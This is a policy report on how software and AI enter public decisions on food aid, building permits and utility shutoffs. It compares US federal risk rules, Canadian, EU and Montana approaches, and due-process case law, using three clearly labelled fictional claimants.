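# Human review and manual fallback for AI-informed decisions on permits, benefits and utility shutoffs

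## How software enters decisions on permits, benefits and shutoffs

Human review and manual fallback are safeguards for decisions that public agencies and utilities make with the help of software. In human review, a person examines the software's output or decision, before or after it takes effect. A manual fallback is a staffed and rehearsed way to make the same decisions without the software. Both safeguards are most needed where a mistake can leave someone without food, housing or electricity.

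An AI-informed decision is one that an AI system's output influences at any step, whether or not a person makes the final choice. The definition must be this broad because software can shape a result long before anyone signs it. An adverse decision denies, reduces or ends a permit, benefit or utility service, or imposes a penalty. The human decision-maker is the official who has legal authority to make the decision and is accountable for it.

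In 2025, 41 US federal agencies listed more than 3,600 uses of AI, five times the 2023 count, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Seventeen of those uses support service delivery and benefits processing at the Social Security Administration, which pays federal pensions and disability benefits. Agencies compile these lists themselves, and clearer reporting rules probably explain some of the growth. The lists also exclude the offices where most people encounter such decisions, since states run food aid, cities issue building permits, and utilities shut off service to homes with unpaid bills.

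Money explains much of the recent interest in software for food aid. States run the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), but the federal government has historically paid for the benefits. Under a 2025 law, states with payment error rates of 6% or more will have to cover 5, 10 or 15% of their benefit costs, in most cases as soon as October 2027. USDA (2026), the federal department in charge of the programme, put the national error rate at 10.62% for fiscal year 2025.

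### Three invented cases

Carla Benning, Tom Rudd and Ruth Halloran are fictional, and their troubles are ordinary.

Benning gets food aid for herself and two children. At renewal she reports earnings of $1,900 a month from a warehouse job. The agency's software compares her form with a state wage database, finds $2,650, and flags an income mismatch. She still qualifies. The database is a few months behind, and the extra $750 comes from a weekend job she left in the spring.

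Rudd wants to turn his garage into a flat. Plan-checking software marks his application non-compliant because it registers the bedroom window as too small to escape through in a fire. The software used the size of the glass pane from one drawing instead of the size of the full opening, which is on another sheet and complies.

Halloran owes her electric utility $412, and the billing system has queued her account for shutoff on Thursday. She agreed to a payment plan by phone last week, but the call-centre worker never entered it. Her husband uses an oxygen machine at night, and his doctor's certificate is in a different file.

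### The steps of a case

All three cases go through roughly the same eight steps, though few offices would use exactly these names for them.

| Step | Benning's food aid | Rudd's permit | Halloran's electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | A web form collects her renewal | A portal accepts drawings and a fee | The billing system records a missed payment |
| Document reading | Software extracts pay figures from her payslips | Software extracts dimensions from the drawings | Software extracts dates from the doctor's certificate |
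| Data matching | Her form against the wage database | The drawings against the building code | The account against payments, plans and medical files |
| Prioritising | A score sends her case for extra checks | Simple applications go ahead of complicated ones | Older and larger debts go to the top |
| Recommendation | "Reduce or close" | "Non-compliant" | "Disconnect" |
| Decision | An eligibility worker sets the benefit | A permit official grants or refuses | A utility employee approves the shutoff, or the system proceeds alone |
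| Notice | A letter gives the reason and the date | A letter lists the defects | A final notice gives the sum and the date |
| Execution | Her benefit card stops filling up | Work cannot start | A remote command switches off the meter |

Early steps that look clerical can do a lot of damage. Shorey (2025), in *AI and Government Workers*, retells what happened when Indiana replaced interviews by career caseworkers with online forms, faxed documents and a call centre. The trouble began with how information came in, well before anyone judged eligibility. The new staff lacked the experience to assess complicated calls, millions of pages overwhelmed the people who were supposed to index them, and denials rose by 50%.

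At the matching step, New York City uses AI to find mismatches in food aid calculations before a worker processes the case, according to Stratman in *NYC using AI to help administer SNAP food-assistance benefits*. Prioritising cases can help or harm the people affected. Social Security's Quick Disability Determination process uses a predictive algorithm to find claims that are very likely to succeed and already have their medical evidence, and moves them up for faster human review. Washington State's proposed pilot would instead look for food aid cases that may contain errors. Its social services secretary, Angela Ramirez, told TVW's *Inside Olympia* (2026) that staff would still make every decision. Faster review doesn't help all disability claimants equally, though. Shorey cites the National Academy of Social Insurance's observation that the Social Security process favours common medical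 conditions, which leaves more complex claims, including those involving mental illness, in the slower queue.

A recommendation is closer to the outcome, and agencies use that closeness as one factor in grading a system's risk. A worker still has to agree with the recommendation, but people tend to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, which is known as automation bias.

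Software can also both make the decision and send the notice. Between 2013 and 2015, a Michigan system called MiDAS sent automated messages to tens of thousands of people telling them they had wrongfully taken unemployment benefits, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026). Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* reports that the state later reviewed 22,000 of the fraud findings and found no fraud in 93% of them.

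Execution requires no judgement. Once an instruction to stop a payment or switch off a meter is in the system, a mistake from any earlier step takes effect unless somebody stops it.

### Fixed rules, scores and generated text

Fixed-rule software applies conditions that a person wrote. For example, a rule might flag every renewal in which reported and recorded income differ by more than $100. The same facts always produce the same flag, and an official can trace the reason. A bad rule therefore affects everyone in the same position. A single product can also combine fixed rules with AI. Michigan's current food aid tool, the Michigan Case Accuracy Review Assistant (MiCARA), uses rules-based indicators and AI to look for errors before a worker approves a case.

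Michigan officials say the tool did 17,500 reviews in three months, but accounts of what it found differ. Michigan Public attributes $150,000 in potential payment errors to about 1,500 case reads, or $100 each, while Blake attributes the same sum to all 17,500 reviews, or less than $9 each. The state has not disclosed how often the tool wrongly flags a case, which is the number Benning would care about.

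Statistical scoring uses a model that finds patterns associated with errors in past cases and gives each new case a score. Nevada uses such a product for food aid. SAS (2026), the company that sells it, describes monthly risk scores that let staff rank cases by the likelihood of an error and the dollars at stake. The company does not give a formula, but a simple one would multiply the two. A 30% chance of a $200 error would then give an expected error of $60 and rank above a 60% chance of a $50 error, which gives $30. Staff would review the $200 case first, even though it has a 70% chance of having no error. A high score is therefore a reason to review a case, but a poor reason to cut someone's benefit.

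Scores are also harder to explain than rules. Brookings notes that administrators can trace an odd result from an ordinary database query step by step, but may struggle to explain or even reproduce the reasoning behind an AI system's suggestion to deny a benefit.

It is too early to tell whether scoring lowers error rates. SAS says that Nevada caseworkers found $130,000 in monthly overpayments in the first two months, and the state says that nobody has suffered a wrongful denial or a delay, but both have a stake in the answer. Florida's error rates don't show whether its software helps or harms, because they cover cases only up to May 2026 and the state signed its contractor on September 11. WLRN's *Florida SNAP error rates are on the rise* (2026) nevertheless suggests that a $4 million machine-learning effort appears to have backfired, because the state's average error rate rose from 14.49%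 to 14.61%.

Generative models, the technology behind ChatGPT, produce new text from patterns in a very large body of existing text. Shorey reported in July 2025 that Nevada was developing one for unemployment appeals. The state designed it to transcribe hearings, summarise the evidence and draft an analysis of whether to approve, deny or modify the claim, which a human reviewer would accept or override. In Los Angeles, a nonprofit's chatbot helps case managers look up benefit rules, including those in a 417-page handbook for a single county programme. It links each answer to its source because generated text can be fluent and wrong. Such errors are harder to notice than a misfiring rule, which leaves a visible flag, because an invented sentence in a case summary looks like all the others.

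### Wrongful denial and wrongful grant

If the agency trusts the database and closes Benning's case, it wrongly denies her benefits, and she bears almost all of the harm, starting with her next grocery bill. Regaining benefits can take a long time. The Spokesman-Review's *Trump's One Big Beautiful Bill has cut food assistance for millions* describes Michelle Flowers, an Arizona mother of four who needed eight months to restore her food aid after it lapsed, and who managed it only because losing her job gave her the time. The article attributes the problem to stricter vetting and thin staffing and doesn't mention AI, but a household is in the same position whatever caused the mistake.

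If Benning still had the weekend job and the agency paid her anyway, that would be a wrongful grant, and taxpayers would bear the cost at first. SNAP recipients must repay overpayments, usually through smaller monthly benefits, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration says the food stamp program is rife with fraud*. Catching an overpayment early can therefore spare a family a debt, which is a decent argument for checking cases before payment.

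In the other two cases, too, each kind of error harms different people. A wrongful refusal costs Rudd months of rent, while a wrongful approval puts a future tenant in a bedroom with no way out. If the utility wrongly disconnects Halloran, her husband's machine stops. If it wrongly leaves a non-paying customer connected, it loses some money, which other customers may have to cover.

Any system that flags cases trades these errors against each other. A lower threshold for suspicion catches more overpayments but also flags more people like Benning. Where a state sets the threshold will depend partly on which mistakes cost it money under federal rules. The payment error rate covers overpayments and underpayments to households that receive aid, but not eligible people whom the state wrongly turned away. In New Mexico, about 93% of payment errors are overpayments, according to KANW's *New Mexico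 agency seeks funds to bring down SNAP error rate* (2025), so a tool that looks for payment errors there will mostly find reasons to pay less.

A separate federal measure, the case and procedural error rate, covers denials, terminations and suspensions. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service put it at 44.5% for fiscal year 2023. The rate includes faulty procedure, unclear notices and late action, so it doesn't show how many of those households were eligible for benefits, but it is still very high. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* figures put the fiscal year 2024 rate at 49.83% in Michigan and 54.99% in Florida. Both states are now spending on AI to reduce their payment error rates, the measure tied to the new cost share.

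### Notice and a hearing: Goldberg v. Kelly

American law had two safeguards against wrongful denial long before this software existed. People receive notice of what the agency plans to do and why, and they can respond at a hearing. In Goldberg v. Kelly (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that welfare recipients must get a hearing before their benefits stop.

The plaintiffs were New York City residents who had lost their aid or were about to lose it. One of them, Juan DeJesus, lost his payments for refusing drug counselling, though he said he did not use drugs. After the suits began, the city adopted a procedure in which a caseworker with doubts about a recipient's eligibility discussed them first with the recipient and then with a supervisor. If the supervisor agreed, the recipient received a letter giving the reasons and had seven days to ask a higher official to review the file, and could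 submit a written statement. If that official also agreed, payments stopped at once. The recipient could appear in person before an independent state hearing officer and question witnesses only after payments had stopped. Recipients who won at that hearing received back pay.

The Court held that this sequence violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of due process. People who qualify for welfare are legally entitled to it, so the state could not defend itself by calling the payments a privilege. To decide how much procedure the state owed them, the Court weighed their loss against the government's interest in acting quickly. A blacklisted contractor or a taxpayer refused an exemption can usually get by until a later hearing. Cutting off welfare during a dispute, Justice William Brennan wrote, may deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits". It also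 makes an appeal harder, because someone searching for the next meal is less able to fight an agency. The later hearing was also slow. State rules required one within ten working days of a request and a decision within twelve more, but counsel conceded at argument that the process took longer in practice.

The hearing did not have to resemble a trial, but the Court required timely notice with detailed reasons, a chance to speak in person and question adverse witnesses, and permission to bring a lawyer. The decision-maker had to be impartial, could not have taken part in the determination under review, and had to give reasons and point to the evidence. A review on paper was not enough because many recipients could not write well enough to make their case, and the caseworker could not safely speak for them, having usually gathered the facts against them. A state could hold only one hearing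 if it kept paying benefits until the full hearing took place.

Justice Hugo Black, one of three dissenters, objected that the ruling forced the government to pay people money it did not owe them and they could never repay. He knew of no other debtor whom the law treated that way, and he expected the ruling to lead to demands for full court review and appointed lawyers. The majority accepted that the state would probably never recover what it paid to ineligible people in the meantime, but judged that wrongly ending an eligible person's benefits was worse.

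Brennan's argument applies more strongly to some of the three invented cases than to others. A stale wage record is a factual mistake that Benning could clear up in one conversation, if it happens while she can still buy food. Rudd has nothing yet for the city to take away, and he can wait, though the delay costs him money. Halloran's household cannot wait, and in Memphis Light v. Craft (1978), the Court extended due process to shutoffs by a city-owned utility.

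## How agencies sort AI uses by risk

Before an agency uses an AI tool, it judges how much harm the tool could do and chooses safeguards to match. Software that could end someone's food aid, for example, gets more testing than software that books meeting rooms. This risk grading covers a whole system, while a hearing helps one person at a time, often after an agency has decided to act against that person. A low grade can remove most of the safeguards at once, and the agency that wants the tool often assigns the grade itself.

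The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how the executive branch runs, sets the rules for US federal agencies. Its 2025 memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, covers AI that federal agencies use and AI that others run on their behalf. It does not cover states, cities and utilities that run their own systems, so Benning, Rudd and Halloran could not rely on it. Their cases still raise the question of how much a tool has to contribute to a decision before the strictest rules apply, which OMB tries to answer in the memo.

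### The federal test

M-25-21 reserves its strictest duties for high-impact AI. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. An agency therefore has to judge both how serious the decision's effects are and how much the decision relies on the AI's output.

The stakes are usually the easier part to judge. OMB lists effects on civil rights, civil liberties and privacy; on access to housing, education, insurance, credit, jobs and other programmes; on access to critical government services; on health and safety; on critical infrastructure; and on strategic assets. Losing food aid would clearly count as one of these effects.

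The AI's role is harder to judge, because OMB does not define "principal basis" and leaves each agency to decide whether an AI output serves as one. OMB's wording allows a decision to have more than one principal basis, so a score could qualify even if a caseworker also interviewed the applicant. A use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so an agency can't avoid the high-impact label just by having someone click "approve". But a footnote adds that AI can be part of a high-stakes process without being high-impact if its output does not actually serve as a principal basis for the result.

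To make sorting easier, OMB lists 15 purposes that it presumes to be high-impact. The item on benefits covers applications for critical federal services and benefits, "determination of continued eligibility for ongoing benefits", fraud detection and penalties. A federal version of Benning's renewal would fit it well. But the presumption applies only to AI that serves as a principal basis for a decision or action, so an agency must still determine whether its AI plays that role, even when the list settles that the stakes are high.

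An agency can also take a listed use out of the category. An "appropriate agency official" explains in writing why the use does not meet the definition and sends the document to the Chief AI Officer, the senior official each agency must appoint to oversee its AI. The Chief AI Officer can overrule that conclusion at any time and must give OMB the document on request. The agency must publish a summary of each determination and the reasons for it, as far as the law allows.

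If a use stays in the category, the agency must follow OMB's seven minimum practices: test the AI before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight with a fail-safe where practicable, offer affected people human review and appeal where appropriate, and invite feedback from users and the public. An agency that cannot meet these requirements must safely stop using the AI.

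The minimum practices have two exceptions. The Chief AI Officer can waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that the practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer cannot delegate that power, must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, and must recertify the waiver every year. A pilot is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer has certified it, but the agency must still apply the practices where practicable and, when possible, let people opt in or out.

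The pilot exemption matters because OMB does not limit how many cases a pilot can cover or how many months it can last. According to Brookings, nearly 60% of the uses whose stage agencies disclosed in 2025 were pilots or had not yet reached deployment. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to fill in the risk-management fields only for fully deployed high-impact uses. A claimant can lose as much money during a pilot as after full deployment, but the public record may contain much less about the pilot system.

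### What changed from the 2024 memo

M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, a Biden administration OMB memo titled *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which had two risk categories. Safety-impacting AI could endanger people, the environment, infrastructure or strategic assets, while rights-impacting AI affected civil rights, equal opportunities or access to essential services. A tool could belong to both. Agencies using rights-impacting AI had extra duties, including checking whether the system performed worse for some demographic groups, telling people when its use led to an adverse decision about them, and letting them choose a human alternative where practicable.

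The 2025 memo merged the categories and dropped the duties to notify people and let them opt out. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, read those deletions as a move away from individual rights and towards general risk management. Friedler contributed to the 2024 memo, so she has some stake in the comparison. She and Selbst were struck most by how much the 2025 memo kept, including the definition of AI, the Chief AI Officers, the public inventory and the duty to stop using non-compliant systems.

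Some of the smaller cuts affect human review. M-24-10 required agencies to identify decisions in which AI could not act without additional human oversight, and to train operators to resist automation bias. Under M-25-21, agencies must provide oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases" and train operators to interpret the output and manage its risks. The new memo doesn't mention automation bias, so agencies could still train operators to resist it, but OMB no longer tells them to. Friedler and Selbst point out that the new memo is about a third shorter, which makes it hard to tell whether OMB meant to change the policy or only to shorten the text.

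The 2024 definitions already used "principal basis", though accounts of the change often treat the phrase as new. Brookings, for instance, describes a move from AI that would "control or significantly influence" outcomes to AI that is the principal basis for them. "Control or significantly influence" appeared in the lists of presumed uses, so a benefits tool that significantly influenced eligibility started out in the rights-impacting category. Only the Chief AI Officer could remove it, after a documented risk assessment and with a report to OMB within 30 days. Under the current memo, fewer tools start on the list, and a less senior official can make the case for taking one off.

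### Canada's four levels and the EU's list

Canadian federal departments grade systems on a scale by filling in a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which produces a score. The federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to systems that assist or replace a human decision-maker's judgement, so a department does not first have to decide whether a tool is a principal basis for the outcome.

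As Friedler and Selbst describe the questionnaire, staff answer questions about how high the stakes are, what the system can do, how easily the department could reverse a decision, and how much the system threatens rights and freedoms. They also identify the area of life the decision affects, and the choices include social assistance and the issuing of permits. Staff can explain many of their answers in text boxes, but the explanations don't affect the score. Their answers to further questions about safeguards can lower the score. The final score puts the system in one of four levels, and the duties grow with the level. These duties cover peer review, notice, explanation, training, human oversight, and the approval a department needs before it can use the system.

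| Level | Likely effect of a decision | Who makes the final decision | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | Software may decide alone | The assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme |
| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | Software may decide alone | The assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme |
| III | High, lasting and hard to reverse | A person | The head of the department |
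| IV | Very high, permanent and irreversible | A person | The Treasury Board, Canada's counterpart to OMB |

Canada's scale avoids the all-or-nothing American test, under which a tool is either high-impact or exempt from the minimum practices. It also lets a department offset a serious risk with enough safeguards elsewhere and end up at a lower level, whereas a US agency has to meet every practice it has not waived. Friedler and Selbst think the Canadian approach is probably easier to complete but less consistent in what it requires. They also note that the only firm barrier to deployment is the rule on who must sign off.

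The EU AI Act, which covers companies as well as public bodies, lists high-risk uses in Annex III. The list includes systems that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Benning's income check would very likely be covered. Rudd's plan-checking software has no obvious place on the list. Annex III also covers safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but the software in Halloran's case, which queues unpaid accounts for disconnection, is hard to describe as one. Disconnection could still have worse consequences for her husband than anything likely to happen to Benning.

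Article 6(3) then exempts some listed systems if they pose no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. A system may qualify if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work that a person has already completed, detects departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing human assessment, or does preparatory work. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, makes this assessment and must document it. That creates much the same temptation as the American test, but the EU also rules out the exemption for any listed system that profiles people. A tool that uses personal data to predict whether a claimant will commit fraud would therefore be unlikely to qualify as preparatory work.

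None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

### What the federal sorting produced

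Agencies labelled 445 of the 3,611 AI uses in the 2025 federal inventory high-impact, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) accounts for 215 of these. The inventory leaves out the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Government Executive reports that the inventory grew by 105% from 2024, while Brookings reports 69%, because they use different totals for 2024.

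High-impact uses make up 12.3% of the 2025 inventory. Rights- and safety-impacting uses made up 16.5% of the 2024 inventory, although there were fewer of them (351). Part of the fall in the share comes from NASA, which listed 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025, only one of them high-impact. NASA told FedScoop that its actual use had not changed much and that it had started reporting research projects it used to leave out (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). Without NASA, the 2025 share would be about 14%, so most of the fall has some other cause.

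Reclassification is a possible cause, but the evidence for it is mixed. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years by agency and name. Of the matched uses that agencies had flagged in 2024, 175 kept a high-impact label and 32 lost it. Another eight uses gained one. More than half of the 32 lost the label because the agency said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, and the downgraded uses included machine learning that helps FBI field offices triage threats. Agencies seem to have removed the label selectively rather than on a large scale, though the matching could not capture every use.

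Agencies also listed 110 uses that were presumed high-impact but, in the agencies' view, did not meet the definition. That is roughly one for every four uses they labelled high-impact. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, told FedScoop that many agencies cited the "principal basis" test as their reason. Outsiders can't tell from the number alone whether the agencies were right. They would need to know what staff did with the AI's output, and the inventory has no field for how often staff follow it.

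### The April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to put the minimum practices in place for high-impact AI uses or end those uses. For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done.

The VA completed the nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. It also moved four others to an earlier stage or retired them, which exempted them. The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued any use that fell short. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed monitoring procedures still in progress and no completed independent review. The State Department's entries for two high-impact uses contained nothing about an established appeal process. Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Transportation and Commerce had neither posted an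 updated inventory nor replied to FedScoop.

Other agencies removed the high-impact label from some of their AI uses. The Environmental Protection Agency removed it from an AI records management system, and the Energy Department removed it from two versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The timing looks bad because the change removed the duty to meet the practices just as that duty became enforceable. The new labels may still be correct. A general office assistant is an odd fit for a category that includes software that decides who gets a pension, and Energy may have been too cautious the first time. The department did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment.

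Waivers were rare. FedScoop found one at the Department of Energy, for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that the department had not classified as high-impact. Reclassifying a tool is simpler than waiving a required practice, because a waiver requires a formal finding by the Chief AI Officer and must be certified again every year.

Even where agencies kept the high-impact label, Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed uses in the 2025 inventory lacked some required information about safeguards. Brookings published that figure on April 15, so it may not reflect everything that agencies added around the deadline. An agency may also have done the required work and left the field blank, but the public has no way to check.

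### Four hard cases

**A fraud flag.** M-25-21 names fraud detection in its item on benefits, so the item seems to cover a flag on a federal benefit claim. The agency can argue that the flag only starts an investigation and that a person decides whether fraud took place. That argument holds if payments continue and the investigator gathers fresh evidence. It fails if the flag freezes payments, because the test covers actions as well as decisions, and the flag would be the main reason for the freeze. An agency should therefore assess each action that follows a flag, and the earlier actions may be more urgent to assess than the final finding of fraud.

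**A queue-ordering tool** ranks cases but doesn't grant or deny them. When staff work through cases in order of score, though, the score is the sole basis for who waits. Whether this counts as a significant effect depends on the harm the wait causes. A disability claimant with no income may lose their home if they wait several extra months. People near the front can also be harmed if the queue is for error checks or, as with Halloran, for disconnection. OMB acknowledges in the same memo that risk can arise when AI merely informs a decision, performs a background task or silently fails to act, but its high-impact definition doesn't clearly cover those situations.

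OMB's reporting guidance treats summarising a long report as a routine use, like scheduling meetings or sorting email, and lets agencies report such uses collectively unless they are high-impact. But Government Executive found "Summarization of Clinical Data" among the VA's high-impact uses. The technology may be similar, but a bad summary of a medical record can leave out an allergy, which is more serious than the time wasted by a bad summary of a policy report. In benefits decisions, the risk depends largely on whether the official still reads the file. If a hearing officer in Nevada worked only from an AI summary of an unemployment appeal, any evidence missing from the summary would not affect the result, and the officer would have no reason to suspect that it existed.

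**Fixed-rule software.** M-25-21 excludes systems whose behaviour depends only on rules that people wrote. The memo therefore doesn't cover a rule that flags every renewal with an income gap of more than $100, even if it closes cases without human involvement. It does cover a statistical model that flags the same renewals and would send Benning the same letter, because OMB says no AI system is too simple to count. Friedler and Selbst give the example of a VA health-risk score that uses logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method.

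Excluding rules-based systems is sensible because government offices run on fixed rules, and a memo that covered all of them would apply to nearly every computer system they use. Rules are also easier to trace than models, though that helps only if someone checks them. Canada's directive includes rules-based systems, which is a better fit for benefits and shutoffs, where a simple rule can do as much harm as a sophisticated model. Products that combine rules and models are harder to classify under M-25-21 because its requirements apply only to the AI functions, not to the whole information system.

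### How narrow should the top tier be?

One reason to keep the top tier narrow is that agencies have limited time to review AI uses. Every high-impact use needs its own testing, impact assessment, independent reviewer, monitoring and training. Agencies have struggled to document these for a few hundred uses, and they probably couldn't manage it for several thousand. Brookings found only 160 federal job listings since the start of 2025 for full-time roles that explicitly required AI expertise. If reviewers had to examine every email sorter, they would have less time for the tools that can cut off someone's income, and the assessments would probably turn into boilerplate. OMB also wants agencies to adopt AI faster, and applying these requirements to harmless tools would delay some useful ones.

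This argument is a good reason to keep meeting schedulers out of the top tier, but a weaker defence of the "principal basis" test, which can also exclude tools with severe effects. An agency could keep the top tier small by considering stakes alone, which would still include a fraud score but exclude a records system.

The objection to "principal basis" is that it rewards an agency for playing down what its software does. An official who describes a score as one input among many, rather than as decisive, avoids the minimum practices and the months of work they require. Either description may be sincere, since most systems combine a machine's output with a person's judgement. Wirtschafter told FedScoop that the definition is "extremely narrow". Friedler told the same outlet that the language could confuse some officials and give others a loophole. She would ask whether the AI is part of the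 decision-making process at all, which she considers a much easier line to draw.

Her question is easier to answer, but using it would cover a great many tools, including a word processor's writing assistant if a caseworker drafts decisions with it. That would be tolerable with graded duties like Canada's, where a minor role in a minor decision leads to modest requirements. It would fit poorly with M-25-21 as it stands, because the memo has only one set of minimum practices for everything that qualifies.

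Broader wording may not be enough if agencies classify their own systems and nobody checks a sample of their answers. California's law on state inventories defines high-risk systems as those that assist or replace human discretion in decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, which is wider than "principal basis". Yet the state's inventory reportedly listed no high-risk systems. Given the size of the state government, agencies probably read the definition narrowly or did not recognise that it covered their tools.

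An agency could instead measure how much the software affects decisions. During a pilot, it could have some workers decide a sample of cases without seeing the software's output, have others decide the same cases with it, and compare the results. If the output changes a substantial share of the decisions, the agency can hardly deny that it is a principal basis for them. If the output changes almost none, the agency has good evidence for a lower risk grade, and perhaps a reason to reconsider paying for the software.

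## When the law requires a person to decide or review

Risk grading leaves agencies considerable choice about safeguards, but some laws limit that choice by requiring a person to take part in certain decisions. These laws, often described collectively as keeping "a human in the loop", impose three different duties. A duty to decide requires an official to make the decision, and software can only advise. A duty of prior review allows software to propose or produce the decision, but a person must examine it before it takes effect. A duty of review on request allows software to decide and act alone, and a person examines the result only if someone asks.

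Benning's renewal would go differently under each. If an official had to decide, an eligibility worwould read her form and the wage record and decide, treating the software's "reduce or close" as one more piece of information. With prior review, the software would draft the closure and the worker would approve or reject it. Her food aid would continue in the meantime, but the worker would start from the software's answer and need a reason to change it. With review on request, her food aid would stop first. She would then have to read the letter, work out that the database was out of date and ask for a person to review the decision, while short of money for food.

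### A person must make the decision

Canada's federal directive requires a person to make the decision at its two highest risk levels. Boston also requires this where generative AI is concerned. Its policy, updated in March, bars employees from using generative AI "to determine constituent eligibility for or access to services or benefits" (City of Boston, 2026). Employees may use approved tools for other work but remain responsible for the results.

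Boston's ban covers only generative AI, which the city defines as technology that creates content such as text, images or computer code. A statistical model that scores housing applications would probably fall outside it, however much weight staff gave the score. The word "determine" is also open to interpretation. A caseworker who asks a chatbot whether an applicant qualifies and copies the answer clearly breaks the rule, but one who asks for a summary of the application and decides from that probably doesn't. However, the policy describes unacceptable uses as ones that "significantly interfere with" decisions about access to services, which might cover a summary that left out half the evidence. Because this is a staff policy rather than a statute, the city's technology department can add or remove banned uses after notifying employees.

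The European Union reaches a similar result by restricting full automation. Since 2018, Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Losing a benefit would qualify. Unlike the US federal memo, Article 22 covers fixed rules as well as machine learning, so it would still apply if an agency used a simple income test to close cases automatically.

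Article 22 makes exceptions that let an organisation automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and contains suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Public agencies will mostly need a law that authorises the automation, because claimants don't sign contracts for their benefits and can hardly refuse consent when they need the money. A national parliament can therefore replace the duty to have a person decide with a weaker one, such as review on request, if the law provides enough protection.

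### Why a score can be the decision: SCHUFA

The word "solely" is a weak point in Article 22. If software produces a score and a bank employee then refuses the loan, the bank can say that a person decided. The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed that argument in December 2023 in SCHUFA (C-634/21).

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. After a lender refused a woman credit on the basis of her score, she asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and how it had used them. The company gave her the score and an outline of its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, so the woman sued the authority in Wiesbaden. The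 court there asked the EU court whether calculating the score could itself be a decision under Article 22.

The EU court held that it can be, if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when it decides whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The court applied three conditions:

- There has to be a decision. The court read the word broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
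- The decision has to rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's software calculated the score without human involvement.
- The decision has to have a legal or similarly significant effect. The German court had found that a poor score led lenders to refuse a loan in almost every case, so the score largely settled the outcome.

The court was also worried that applicants would have nobody to ask how their scores were calculated. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the rules for automated decisions would not require SCHUFA to explain its scoring, and the lender usually wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition, which applies whether or not the person affected objects. Article 22 therefore requires a human to decide, although its exceptions can lead to review on request.

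SCHUFA concerned private lending and does not settle how Article 22 applies to a benefits office that buys fraud scores from a company, but its reasoning fits that situation well. A caseworker who closes nearly every high-scoring case adds little to the score, and the claimant faces the same gap if the caseworker can't explain the score. The court did not say how much reliance on a score counts as "strongly". The pilot comparison that would test for a "principal basis" could also give an agency some evidence on this.

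Under the ruling, whether a company's score counts as a decision depends on how clients use it, which the company may be unable to see or control. The same score could be a prohibited decision when one client follows it automatically and only information when another investigates further. This burdens the company, but otherwise two organisations could avoid Article 22 by dividing one decision between them.

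### A person must review before the decision takes effect

The Montana Code Annotated's *Required review* (2025), section 2-21-104, has been in force since October 2025. It covers any recommendation or decision that a public body or state officer gets from an AI system, if it "could impact the rights, duties, or privileges and immunities of a person". A human in an "appropriate responsible position" must review the output and be able to reject or change it. The section does not specify when the review must happen. The natural reading is that it must happen before anyone acts on the output, because a recommendation is hard to reject after someone has carried it out, but the law would be clearer if it stated this.

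The phrase "could impact the rights" is broad. The duty applies even if an official gives the output very little weight, because the law has no equivalent of the federal "principal basis" test. The effect need not be significant, or even harmful. The wording would naturally cover a building permit or a demand to repay benefits, and read literally it would cover a parking fine. It also covers recommendations to approve, so a Montana agency cannot use machine learning to grant straightforward applications without assigning someone to review them. That review protects the public against wrongful grants, but it also makes people with simple, valid claims wait.

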